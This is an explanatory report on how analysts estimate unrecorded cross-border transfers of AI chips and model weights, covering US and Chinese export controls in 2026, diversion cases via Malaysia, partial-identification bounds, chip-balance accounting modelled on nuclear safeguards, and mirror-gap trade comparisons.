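# Estimating risk from unmonitored transfers of AI model weights and compute

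## What counts as an unmonitored transfer

An unmonitored transfer is a movement of artificial intelligence (AI) model weights or computing power across a border that no authority records, whether or not it is legal. Developers train AI models on specialised chips, and both the chips and the finished models cross borders. Governments record some of these movements through customs declarations, export licences and company reports. Analysts try to estimate how likely and how large the unrecorded transfers are, mainly because the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since 2022 and wants to know how well the restriction works. Most published estimates therefore concern chips from the American company Nvidia that reached China. There is now little doubt that some do. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee that he believed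 smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

### Chips, compute and weights

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games, but their ability to process a lot of data at once also suits them to training and running AI models. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers and the servers in racks, which are housed in data centres. The owners use the machines themselves or rent out time on them.

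Compute is the computing power that these chips supply, whether the user owns or rents them. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the number of 8-bit operations per second that a single Nvidia H100 performs, so a chip that performs twice as many counts as two. US regulators use a related scale, total processing performance (TPP). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a conversion of 12 million TPP to about 750 H100s, or roughly 16,000 TPP per H100. The newer H200 has the same values on both scales, because they measure arithmetic speed and ignore its larger memory.

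Model weights are the numbers, or parameters, that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts four recent Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters. At one byte each, two trillion parameters make a file of about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner won't find anything missing. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights). Others keep them on their own servers and let customers use the model only through an application programming interface, or API (closed weights).

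An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods or technology to certain places or users without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US controls on chips. Diversion means sending controlled goods to a destination or user other than the one declared. Transshipment means moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination, which is ordinary in trade on its own, but a single shipment can involve both. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers intercepted 30 AI servers, worth about $12.2 million, in the free trade zone of the country's main airport. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another, with papers describing them as electric components.

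### Recorded and lawful are separate questions

Both lawful and unlawful transfers occur with and without records, although writers on the subject often use "smuggled" and "untracked" interchangeably.

A licensed sale is recorded and lawful. BIS's *News and Updates* states that since January 2026 BIS has considered licences for H200 sales to China case by case. One condition in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to US customers.

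Unlawful shipments can also leave records. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines worth about $126 million through its Korean subsidiary to a restricted company in China without a licence. BIS did not mention any false declarations in its account, so customs entries for the machines presumably exist.

Most people think of an unmonitored transfer as a diverted server. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* describes a rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's restricted Blackwell generation that was found in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the rack, used the serial numbers to trace it to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte had sold the rack to that customer in late 2025 with all the required export permits.

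| | Lawful | Unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Licensed sale: H200 chips go to an approved buyer in China | Unlicensed sale with ordinary paperwork: Applied Materials' machines go to China through Korea |
| Unrecorded | Downloaded open model; foreign data centre rented to a Chinese company in amounts too small to need a licence | Diverted server: the Blackwell rack goes from Malaysia to Shanghai |

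One object can pass through more than one cell. Gigabyte's sale of the rack to Malaysia belongs in the top left cell, and only the onward trip belongs in the bottom right, so export statistics would correctly count the rack as a sale to Malaysia. The onward trip still counts as unrecorded even though Gigabyte later investigated it, because a record here means one that an authority makes at the time. A case that comes to light afterwards is a detection. The servers at the Malaysian airport had a customs entry, but it listed electric components, which made it practically useless for counting chips.

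Rented compute is hard to classify because lawyers disagree about whether it was lawful until recently. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS once advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies therefore rented chips in South-East Asia that they could not buy. BIS now maintains that a rule of October 2023 already required a licence to send chips to a third country if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of the data centre's compute remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this as a retroactive prohibition that will surprise many companies. The dispute could change the status of a large stock of compute from lawful to unlawful even though no chips moved. That would sharply raise an estimate of unlawful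 transfers without changing an estimate of unmonitored ones, which is a good reason to define the quantity by the record and treat legality as a separate label.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a Malaysian company resells a server to another company in the same city. The sale is not an unmonitored transfer because the server does not cross a border. US law is broader and covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country" transfers. Under the newest rule, a data centre makes an in-country transfer just by switching its chips from a permitted use to a prohibited one. Resale still matters to an estimator because it breaks the chain of documents between the first buyer and the last, and because someone who counts offers for sale may count a smuggled chip twice if it changes hands twice inside China.

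Training a model abroad and bringing it home involves two transfers. For example, a Chinese developer might rent chips in Thailand to train a model, which is a use of compute across a border, and then send itself the finished weights over the internet. The first step now needs a US licence above a certain size, and the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS extends the requirement to renters from elsewhere who train models for Chinese companies or supply them with models. The weights are less restricted, because the same rule deleted the US control on them, along with a companion provision for models made abroad. Estimators do best to log the compute in H100e and the model as a separate event, because adding the two together would count one capability twice.

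Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, moves capability without moving weights, so it falls outside the definition. However, in June 2026 the Commerce Department treated API access to two closed models from the American developer Anthropic as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under that interpretation, a foreign customer who asked either model a question received an export, even if the customer never trained a model on the answer.

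### The law in December 2026

The American controls date from October 2022. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) describe restrictions on certain advanced chips, transactions for supercomputers and dealings with listed organisations, as well as new controls on chipmaking. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls a year later, and BIS now bases its older claim over rented compute on that revision.

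In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) went much further. It sorted countries into tiers, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and added the first control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce this "AI Diffusion Rule", and it never did. A new rule formally ended it on 19 November 2026, as BIS confirms on its website.

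Two parts of the November rule affect estimates. The first requires a licence to send advanced chips to, or transfer them within, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier reports every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports must contain, including the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports will give BIS detailed records of shipments that previously left little more than a customs entry.

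The second part applies to data centres anywhere in the world. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls by computing remotely in third countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres that pool their workloads count as one. Compute used only to rank or recommend products and content is exempt if the supplier files a report. Data centres that already provide significant compute to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for all of this, since Congress has not passed the bill that would have given it power over remote access.

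The general policy for direct sales to China is still a presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for certain less powerful chips, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). In July 2026 BIS loosened its rules for the United Arab Emirates, allowing the country's government and certain companies to receive advanced chips there without a licence.

The United States no longer has a standing export control on model weights. The 2025 rule never covered open weights, and the November rule removed 4E091, the entry for closed ones (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The government has shown that it can act without such an entry. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including the company's own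 foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a provision about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown considered the letter's worldwide reach unprecedented, and one customer sued. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). Closed weights can therefore be exported without a specific licence today, though a single letter could change that for any one developer, and stealing them would still break other laws.

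Since 2025, Malaysia has required permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* described this as effectively an extension of US controls. It is unclear how binding the requirement is. According to The Rakyat Post, the government concedes that it has no specific law to stop the physical re-export of chips, which is hard to reconcile with customs seizing servers that lack a permit. The trade minister has also urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers, which suggests that the government has no complete list of its own. His deputy told parliament that operators of data centres with advanced chips must follow the new US rule.

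On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to ChinaTalk, companies would need a licence to export the weights and private know-how of a model that passes any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on some public measure. The largest training runs for released Chinese models used about a fifth of the first threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the draft a little more narrowly, as covering models trained on "important data", and adds that deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export. The ministry's spokesperson said in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that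 the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases.

The list is a draft, but a requirement that exporters register any export of the listed technologies in advance took effect immediately. The form covers exports made without a contract, which, according to ChinaTalk, may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group. Some transfers of Chinese weights may therefore enter an official record for the first time, if the companies choose to report them.

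### Whether, how much and how harmful

Estimating unmonitored transfers can mean estimating any of three quantities: the probability that a transfer occurred between given places in a given period, the amount transferred (measured in H100e for compute), or the harm the transfer makes possible. That harm depends on what the recipient can now do that it could not do before.

The Shanghai rack is near-conclusive evidence that unmonitored transfers of Blackwell chips have occurred. It shows that at least 72 chips were transferred but sets no upper limit, and it is even weaker evidence about harm. BIS's threshold for rented compute, about 750 H100s, is a rough official judgement of where foreign use begins to matter. WilmerHale considers it low because the abandoned 2025 rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order, without a licence.

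Unlike with compute, quantity hardly matters for model weights, because anyone with one copy can make more at almost no cost. The risk depends almost entirely on whether a first copy got out and what its holder could do with it. An open model's weights are already public, so downloads across borders are certain and nobody can count them all, but each additional download adds little to what the world could already do with the model.

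## What can be concluded when records are missing

Quantity matters a great deal for compute, unlike for weights. Analysts state it as a bound, a best estimate or a 90% interval, and readers often confuse these.

### Bounds, best estimates and intervals

A bound is a limit that the true value cannot pass if the stated assumptions hold. The 72 chips in the Shanghai rack are a lower bound on the number of Blackwell chips that have reached China without a record, and this bound requires very few assumptions. A bound does not come with a probability, and if one of its assumptions is false, the true value could be anywhere.

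A best estimate is the single number an analyst would pick if they had to pick one. It is usually the median, meaning the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the values the analyst considers possible, which leaves a one in ten chance that the true value lies outside it.

All three appear in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figures come from a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain input at random many times to produce a range of results. The study calls 1.6 million an "upper bound", but it is not a maximum. The model gives a 5% chance that the total is higher, and one of the two calculations that Epoch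 AI combined to produce the interval has a 95th percentile of 2.3 million.

Publicly alleged cases total nearly 300,000 H100e. This figure omits any cases that have not come to light, but Epoch AI calls it "neither a ceiling nor a floor" because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI still considers it almost certain that the true total is higher. "Almost certain" here means about 95%, because the 5th percentile of its model is 290,000.

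Intervals also depend on how the analyst describes each uncertain input, so two careful analysts with the same records can publish different intervals without either making a mistake. But if they share both records and assumptions, they should arrive at the same bounds.

### Missing at random and not at random

Records are missing at random if recorded and unrecorded shipments that look alike in everything the analyst can see are also alike in what the analyst wants to know. Suppose a hard drive fails and a customs office loses a fifth of its declarations. The failure had nothing to do with where the shipments were going, so the surviving declarations are a fair sample and the analyst can scale them up. The condition can hold even if the losses are uneven. If the office closes on Sundays, when most cargo goes by air, its records will contain too little air freight. An analyst who knows this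 can use weekday air freight to estimate Sunday's, as long as the two are otherwise similar.

Records are "missing not at random" when the missing fact itself affects whether a record exists. For example, a freight agent might declare a server bound for Germany but hide one bound for Shanghai. The second server is then absent from the records because of its destination, which is what the analyst wants to know. The surviving declarations will contain few servers bound for China, however many went there.

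Hidden transfers are nearly always of this kind, because people hide them in response to a rule about destinations or users. False declarations have the same effect as absent ones. A search of customs data for AI servers would have missed the machines at the Malaysian airport, because their papers described electric components. Lawful transfers go unrecorded for more varied reasons. Nobody counts downloads of open models, wherever the user is, so the lack of records has little to do with destination. Data centres that stay below the US licence threshold for Chinese customers leave no record because the amounts are small. Those records are not missing at random either, but the analyst knows the threshold and can use it as a cap for each data centre.

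Analysts sometimes assume that data are missing at random because they have no better assumption. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 systems, which they estimate covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The United States has about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China 15%. They believe this distribution is "broadly representative", which assumes that the systems they missed resemble the ones they found. They considered whether Chinese owners had become more secretive and concluded that any such change had not affected their coverage.

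Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) later put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The earlier figure is based on where large systems are located, while this one is based on who owns all leading chips, and the Chinese share had also been falling. Still, a nearly threefold difference is some reason to doubt that the sample was representative.

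### Worst-case bounds

*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski 2003) argues that inference always requires assumptions about the population and the sampling process, as well as data. It separates problems of statistical inference from problems of identification. More data will reduce a statistical problem, such as a small sample, but an identification problem remains no matter how much data of the same kind the analyst collects. If customs officers miss a fifth of all shipments, ten years of their records will omit the same share as one year. Partial identification means reporting every value that the data and the stated assumptions allow, even if the result is a range.

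Let r be the share of shipments that customs records, k the share of recorded shipments that go to China, and u the share of unrecorded shipments that go there. The true share going to China, s, is the weighted average of the two groups:

s = r × k + (1 − r) × u

The analyst knows r and k but not u. Since u is a share, it must lie between 0 and 1, and putting in those two extremes gives the worst-case bounds:

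r × k ≤ s ≤ r × k + (1 − r)

The distance between the bounds is 1 − r, the missing share. *Partial Identification*, a set of notes on the method, applies the same formula to houses that never go on the market, with the bounds set by supposing that all of them would have sold or that none would.

Suppose 1,000 shipments of equal size leave a port in a year. Customs records 800 of them, and 40 of those go to China. If none of the 200 unrecorded shipments goes to China, the true share is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. If all of them do, it is 240 in 1,000, or 24%. The records are compatible with anything in between. An analyst who assumed the records were missing at random would report 5%, near the bottom of the range.

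Low coverage makes worst-case bounds almost useless. If the supercomputer dataset covers 15% of world performance and China has 15% of the covered performance, China's share of the world total could be anywhere from about 2% to about 87%.

The analyst can narrow the range only by making assumptions about the unrecorded shipments. The table adds these assumptions to the port example one at a time, except in the last row, where a new assumption replaces the earlier ones.

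| Assumption about the 200 unrecorded shipments | Share of all shipments going to China | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4–24% | Only if the counts are wrong |
| They are at least as likely to go to China as recorded ones | 5–24% | Most gaps are clerical and occur on other routes |
| In addition, at most half of them go to China | 5–14% | Smuggling to China explains most of the gap |
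| In addition, they are at most three times as likely to go to China as recorded ones | 5–7% | Shippers to China have a much stronger motive to hide |
| They are exactly as likely to go to China as recorded ones (missing at random) | 5% | Destination affects concealment at all |

Raising the lower limit from 4% to 5% requires only the assumption that shippers hide trips to China more often than trips to Canada, which few people would dispute. Lowering the upper limit is harder. To claim that at most half of the unrecorded shipments go to China, the analyst needs outside evidence, such as inspections of a random sample of undeclared crates. The "three times" assumption gives a narrow range, but customs records cannot support or refute it, and it becomes less plausible as the controls get stricter.

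Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which he states in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* as "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." He criticises researchers who adopt untenably strong assumptions to obtain a single number and then use it to choose a supposedly optimal policy. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) also stresses that some assumptions are more credible than others. This is a good reason to publish the ranges in layers, as in the table, with each layer adding an assumption, so that readers can stop at the last one they believe.

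An official who has to set an enforcement budget may reasonably find "4–24%" unhelpful and will probably want a best estimate as well. The range is still worth reporting beside that estimate because it shows how much of the estimate's precision comes from the records and how much from the analyst's judgment.

The port example also assumes that someone has counted all the shipments, including the unrecorded ones, and that they are all the same size. Nobody knows the number or size of smuggled chip shipments. If unrecorded shipments can be of any number and size, customs records set no upper bound on the compute that has moved. Analysts need a total from another source, most obviously the number of chips that manufacturers have made.

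### The balance of chips produced and traced

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's data for a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, 1.12 million belong to customers in China and 3.36 million to other owners, a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

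The "chips" in the paper are measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI attributes around 5 million H100e to Google, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips is lower because one Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e.

The number of chips produced is itself an estimate, because Epoch AI does not count chips as they leave the factory. For Nvidia, it takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI compute, splits it among chip models using remarks to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price. The Nvidia data start in 2022 and exclude gaming GPUs. Epoch AI identifies the chips' owners from analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending. The largest owners are five American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which together own over 70% of the total.

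The traced share is 78%, so the balance resembles the port example. The 1.12 million H100e in China are 5.5% of the total, which matches the figure of just over 5% for chips that Chinese companies bought openly or from domestic makers such as Huawei. Any smuggled chips must therefore be elsewhere in the balance, most likely among the 3.36 million. Anywhere from none to all of those could be in China, so smuggled compute is between 0 and 3.36 million H100e, provided that the total is right and the traced owners still have their chips. Epoch AI's 90% interval lies entirely within these bounds.

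The upper figure is too high, because it assumes that smaller cloud companies own no chips. Tesla alone has disclosed 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI also lists AI-focused cloud companies such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing that governments outside the United States support. Sovereign AI projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. An analyst can lower the upper figure by subtracting the chips that each of these owners holds.

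Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat this as an approximate bound on the largest hidden cluster. They don't list the owners who would account for the difference, and elsewhere in the paper they put the chips without a known owner at "hundreds of thousands to millions". The million is therefore better treated as a rough best estimate rather than a bound. A true cap on all hidden compute would also cap the largest single cluster, but only loosely, because the chips could be spread over many buildings.

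### When the remainder is not a cap

The subtraction works only if the traced owners still have their chips. Epoch AI's data mostly trace purchases, and a buyer can pass chips on. Epoch AI acknowledges assuming that Nvidia did not credit its largest customers with sales that ended up in mainland China. If traced owners had passed on a share d of their 15.7 million H100e, the cap would rise from 3.36 million to 3.36 + 15.7 × d million. If d were 5%, the increase would be 785,000, more than the median estimate for all smuggling.

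It seems fairly safe to assume that hyperscalers still hold the chips they bought, because they buy them for their own data centres and most smuggled chips appear to have gone through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. The assumption is less safe for those smaller companies. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove diversion, and the model in Epoch AI's smuggling study allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China. But an analyst who treated Megaspeed as a known owner and subtracted all 136,000 would have excluded the suspicious chips from the total left unaccounted for.

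So the wide cap of 3.36 million is reasonably well supported, but the figure of one million is not, because it depends on trusting many small companies. Most of the large allegations of diversion involve companies of that kind.

The balance can also become circular if the ownership data already include an estimate of smuggled chips. Epoch AI (2026) added its estimate to the data on 30 April 2026 as a separate category, "China (smuggled)", which appears on the chart only if the reader switches it on. The change is easy to miss because some older passages in the documentation still describe the Chinese figures as excluding smuggling.

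If an analyst subtracts every listed owner, including this category, and the smuggled chips come out of the 3.36 million, the median estimate of 660,000 reduces the remainder to 2.7 million. The lower number adds no evidence about smuggling and cannot be used to check the 660,000, because it was calculated partly from that estimate. Similarly, the Chinese categories add up to about 1.8 million H100e, which agrees with the smuggling study, but this doesn't confirm the study because the sum already includes its estimate. An independent test has to leave the category out, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for China evidently does.

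Rented compute falls outside the balance altogether, because the data assign a chip to the cloud company that owns it, whoever uses it.

### How nuclear inspectors treat missing material

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with remainders like this for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, calls the remainder "material unaccounted for" (MUF). For each part of a plant and each accounting period, the operator calculates:

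MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is PB + X − Y − PE, where PB is the amount on hand at the start, X the additions, Y the removals, and PE the amount on hand at the end. A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg should have 90 kg. If the operator finds 89 kg, the MUF is 1 kg.

Inspectors interpret that kilogram differently depending on the material. If a plant handles separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects a MUF of exactly zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. The agency expects a non-zero result for powders or liquids handled in bulk. Measurement error alone will produce a gap even when nothing is missing, as Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* points out, so inspectors need further tests before they can conclude that material has been lost. The agency's reference values for the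 uncertainty of a balance, given as standard deviations, range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 25% for separate waste stores, with 1% for plutonium reprocessing.

Chips have serial numbers and can be counted individually, but current estimates treat them like a bulk material, using revenue in place of weight. The resulting errors are larger than those in a nuclear reprocessing plant. Nvidia's chief executive disclosed that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. The difference is more than a million H100e, although an overcount of older Hopper chips offsets some of it. Bookkeeping errors can be as large. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "other". This had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e,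 or about 5%, which is more than the median estimate of all smuggled compute.

Suppose that analysts knew every legitimate owner and tried to detect smuggling from the compute left unaccounted for. If their errors were normally distributed and they accepted a false alarm 5% of the time, they would raise the alarm at a gap of 1.645 standard deviations. A real loss would have to be twice as large, 3.29 standard deviations, for them to catch it 95% of the time. If the standard deviation were 1% of 20.2 million H100e, the accuracy the IAEA expects of plutonium reprocessing, the smallest loss they could reliably detect would be about 660,000 H100e, which happens to be Epoch AI's median. With a standard deviation of 5%, it would be 3.3 million, or nearly everything in the "other" category.

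The reprocessing plant at Tokai in Japan shows how misleading a raw remainder can be. In January 2003 government scientists announced that the plant should have extracted 206 kg more plutonium since 1977 than the 6.9 tons it had produced, a gap of about 3%. By April they had cut the figure to 59 kg, under 1%. *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (The Japan Times, 2003) reported that the science ministry blamed a computational error and ruled out any removal of plutonium. *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (UN News) reported that the IAEA confirmed the past measurement errors but remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. That confidence rested partly on independent data that IAEA inspectors had collected on visits since 1977. Chip analysts have no such data for most owners.

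Material can also go missing on paper while it is still inside the plant. *Sellafield* (2026), by the British nuclear regulator ONR, describes a visit in November 2025 to a part of the Sellafield site where reprocessing had ended. The accounts there had shown a loss of material but now showed a gain. Operators had previously recorded some material as "hold-up", meaning it remained in the equipment, and they expected to recover it as they cleaned out the plant. ONR found only minor shortfalls, including that the operator no longer assessed such differences quantitatively.

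Chips that have been sold but not yet switched on can be mistaken for missing ones. The estimate for xAI relies mainly on computing capacity already running, so chips that xAI has bought but not yet switched on probably fall into the "other" category. Epoch AI also estimates that the cloud company CoreWeave had about 79,000 GPUs waiting for power at the end of 2025. A comparison of chips sold with chips running would have counted them as missing.

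Chip analysts have less reason than nuclear inspectors to worry about secret production. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, called the verification of declared plants the foundation of IAEA safeguards, but noted that the crises in Iraq, North Korea and Iran had drawn attention to undeclared ones. A secret plant can produce material that never enters any balance. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today, because such factories are too large and complex. The total supply of chips is therefore easier to estimate than the total supply of plutonium, though present estimates are rough and it is difficult to check which chips owners still have.

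The IAEA supplements its accounts with seals and cameras, which help to show that nobody has moved material between inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes a similar approach for chips, verifying that any attempt to make them secretly, or to remove them from declared sites or from transport, would have been detected. That would limit hidden compute without any subtraction, but it cannot be done retroactively for chips sold between 2022 and 2025. For those chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a simpler check, in which inspectors visit data centres, compare the chips' unique identifiers with the records and count them. If an owner could not produce a chip, inspectors would know which device was missing and who first bought it, as with the rack that Gigabyte traced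 from Shanghai back to Malaysia.

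## Comparing what exporters and importers record

The exporting country's customs office records a declared shipment when it leaves, and the importing country's office records it when it arrives. Anyone can compare these records without visiting a data centre. The difference between the two countries' totals is called the mirror gap. If someone declares a shipment to one office but hides it from the other, the gap changes by the shipment's value. Honest trade also produces gaps, and most of the work is distinguishing them from gaps caused by hidden shipments.

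### Two records of one shipment

Suppose a company in Malaysia sells a server to a company in China for $400,000. The seller files an export declaration with Malaysian customs, stating the product code, value, quantity and destination. The code comes from the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of goods. The first six digits mean the same thing everywhere, and each country can add more. The value is normally "free on board", meaning the price of the server once it is on the plane.

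The buyer files a separate declaration with Chinese customs and chooses a product code independently. This time the value includes insurance and freight, which might bring it to $404,000. The buyer also states the country of origin, where the manufacturer made the server. Each government adds up its declarations by product and partner country and sends the totals to the United Nations, which publishes them in a database called Comtrade. Outsiders can rarely see individual declarations, so they compare the totals:

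mirror gap = importing country's figure − exporting country's figure

Here the gap is $4,000, all of it freight and insurance. If the seller had declared the server as electric components, Malaysia's total for servers would be zero and the gap would be $404,000.

The gap is positive when exporters hide goods to evade export controls, and negative when importers hide them to avoid tariffs. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a negative gap in trade between China and the United States. It has widened sharply since the trade war began in 2018, and widened by another $25 billion in 2025, partly because importers underreport what they bring in from China.

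### Missing imports from Hong Kong

Economists used to treat mirror gaps mostly as measurement error. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2003) asked whether the gaps were larger where importers had more to gain from cheating. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper in 2004, and later work on mirror gaps has largely followed its design.

The paper compares Hong Kong's exports to China with China's imports from Hong Kong in 1998, product by product. China kept a single tariff schedule throughout that year, so each product had one tax rate (tariff plus value-added tax). Fisman and Wei started with 5,113 products at the six-digit level. They dropped those with missing records or inconsistent tax rates, and those for which less than 1% of Hong Kong's exports to China were direct exports rather than other countries' goods passing through. This left 1,663 products, for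 which they estimated:

log(exports) − log(imports) = α + β × tax rate + error

The subtraction here is in the opposite order from the formula above, so a larger gap means more missing imports. The estimate of β was 2.93, meaning that the gap was about 3% larger when the tax on a product was one percentage point higher. If one product's tax rate were ten points higher than another's, its ratio of exports to imports would be about a third higher.

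The size of the gap was a poor measure of how much tax importers evaded, because the records were very noisy. Other countries' goods passing through Hong Kong were worth more than five times its direct exports to China. Chinese customs was supposed to record those goods under their country of origin, but it sometimes recorded them under Hong Kong. This inflated the import figures so much that the average gap was negative, as if importers had declared more than they bought. The average rose above zero when Fisman and Wei left out the half of the products most exposed to the problem.

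But the tax on a product was the same whether it came from Hong Kong or only passed through, so customs officers' mistakes about origin should have been unrelated to the tax rate. Such mistakes change α and add to the error term without biasing β. Fisman and Wei could therefore measure how evasion responded to tax even though they couldn't measure total evasion.

Fisman and Wei also worked out how importers cheated. If importers relabel goods as something similar with a lower tax, the gap for a product should grow when the tax on similar products falls. They added the average tax on other products in the same four-digit category to their regression and found this pattern, with a coefficient between −3 and −4.6. In 1996, for example, the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed types of furniture than for the least taxed. After China made furniture taxes uniform in 1997, the difference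 fell to about 3%. They also found some evidence that importers understated prices, but little that importers understated total quantities.

Two further checks support the link to evasion. Tax rates had no effect on the gap for goods that were fully exempt from tariffs, where importers had nothing to gain from evasion. Fisman and Wei also compared changes in tax rates between 1997 and 1998 with changes in the gap, which removes the effect of product differences that stay constant over time, and found a similar but slightly smaller effect.

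### The gap between Malaysia and China

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) applies a mirror comparison to AI hardware. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

Smugglers would have little reason to lie to Chinese customs. The US controls make it an offence to send the chips, but for most of this period China had no comparable ban on importing them. China charges no tariff on servers, and a business can usually deduct the value-added tax it pays at the border from the tax it owes on its own sales. A false declaration would therefore save little money and could be dangerous. Fisman and Wei mention that China had executed some importers and customs officials for evading tariffs.

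A truthful entry also gives the buyer papers to show an insurer, a lender or the next buyer. At least some buyers of diverted hardware seem to use formal finance. The Rakyat Post reports that financing documents linked the Blackwell rack to the data centre in Shanghai.

An exporter in Malaysia, by contrast, has a reason not to declare China as the destination, because US investigators might later obtain the declaration as evidence. Malaysia's permit requirement, in effect since 14 July 2025, also obliges exporters to notify the government at least 30 days before shipping, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). If smuggling explains the gap, Malaysia's figure should have fallen further below China's after that date. Monthly records could show whether it did.

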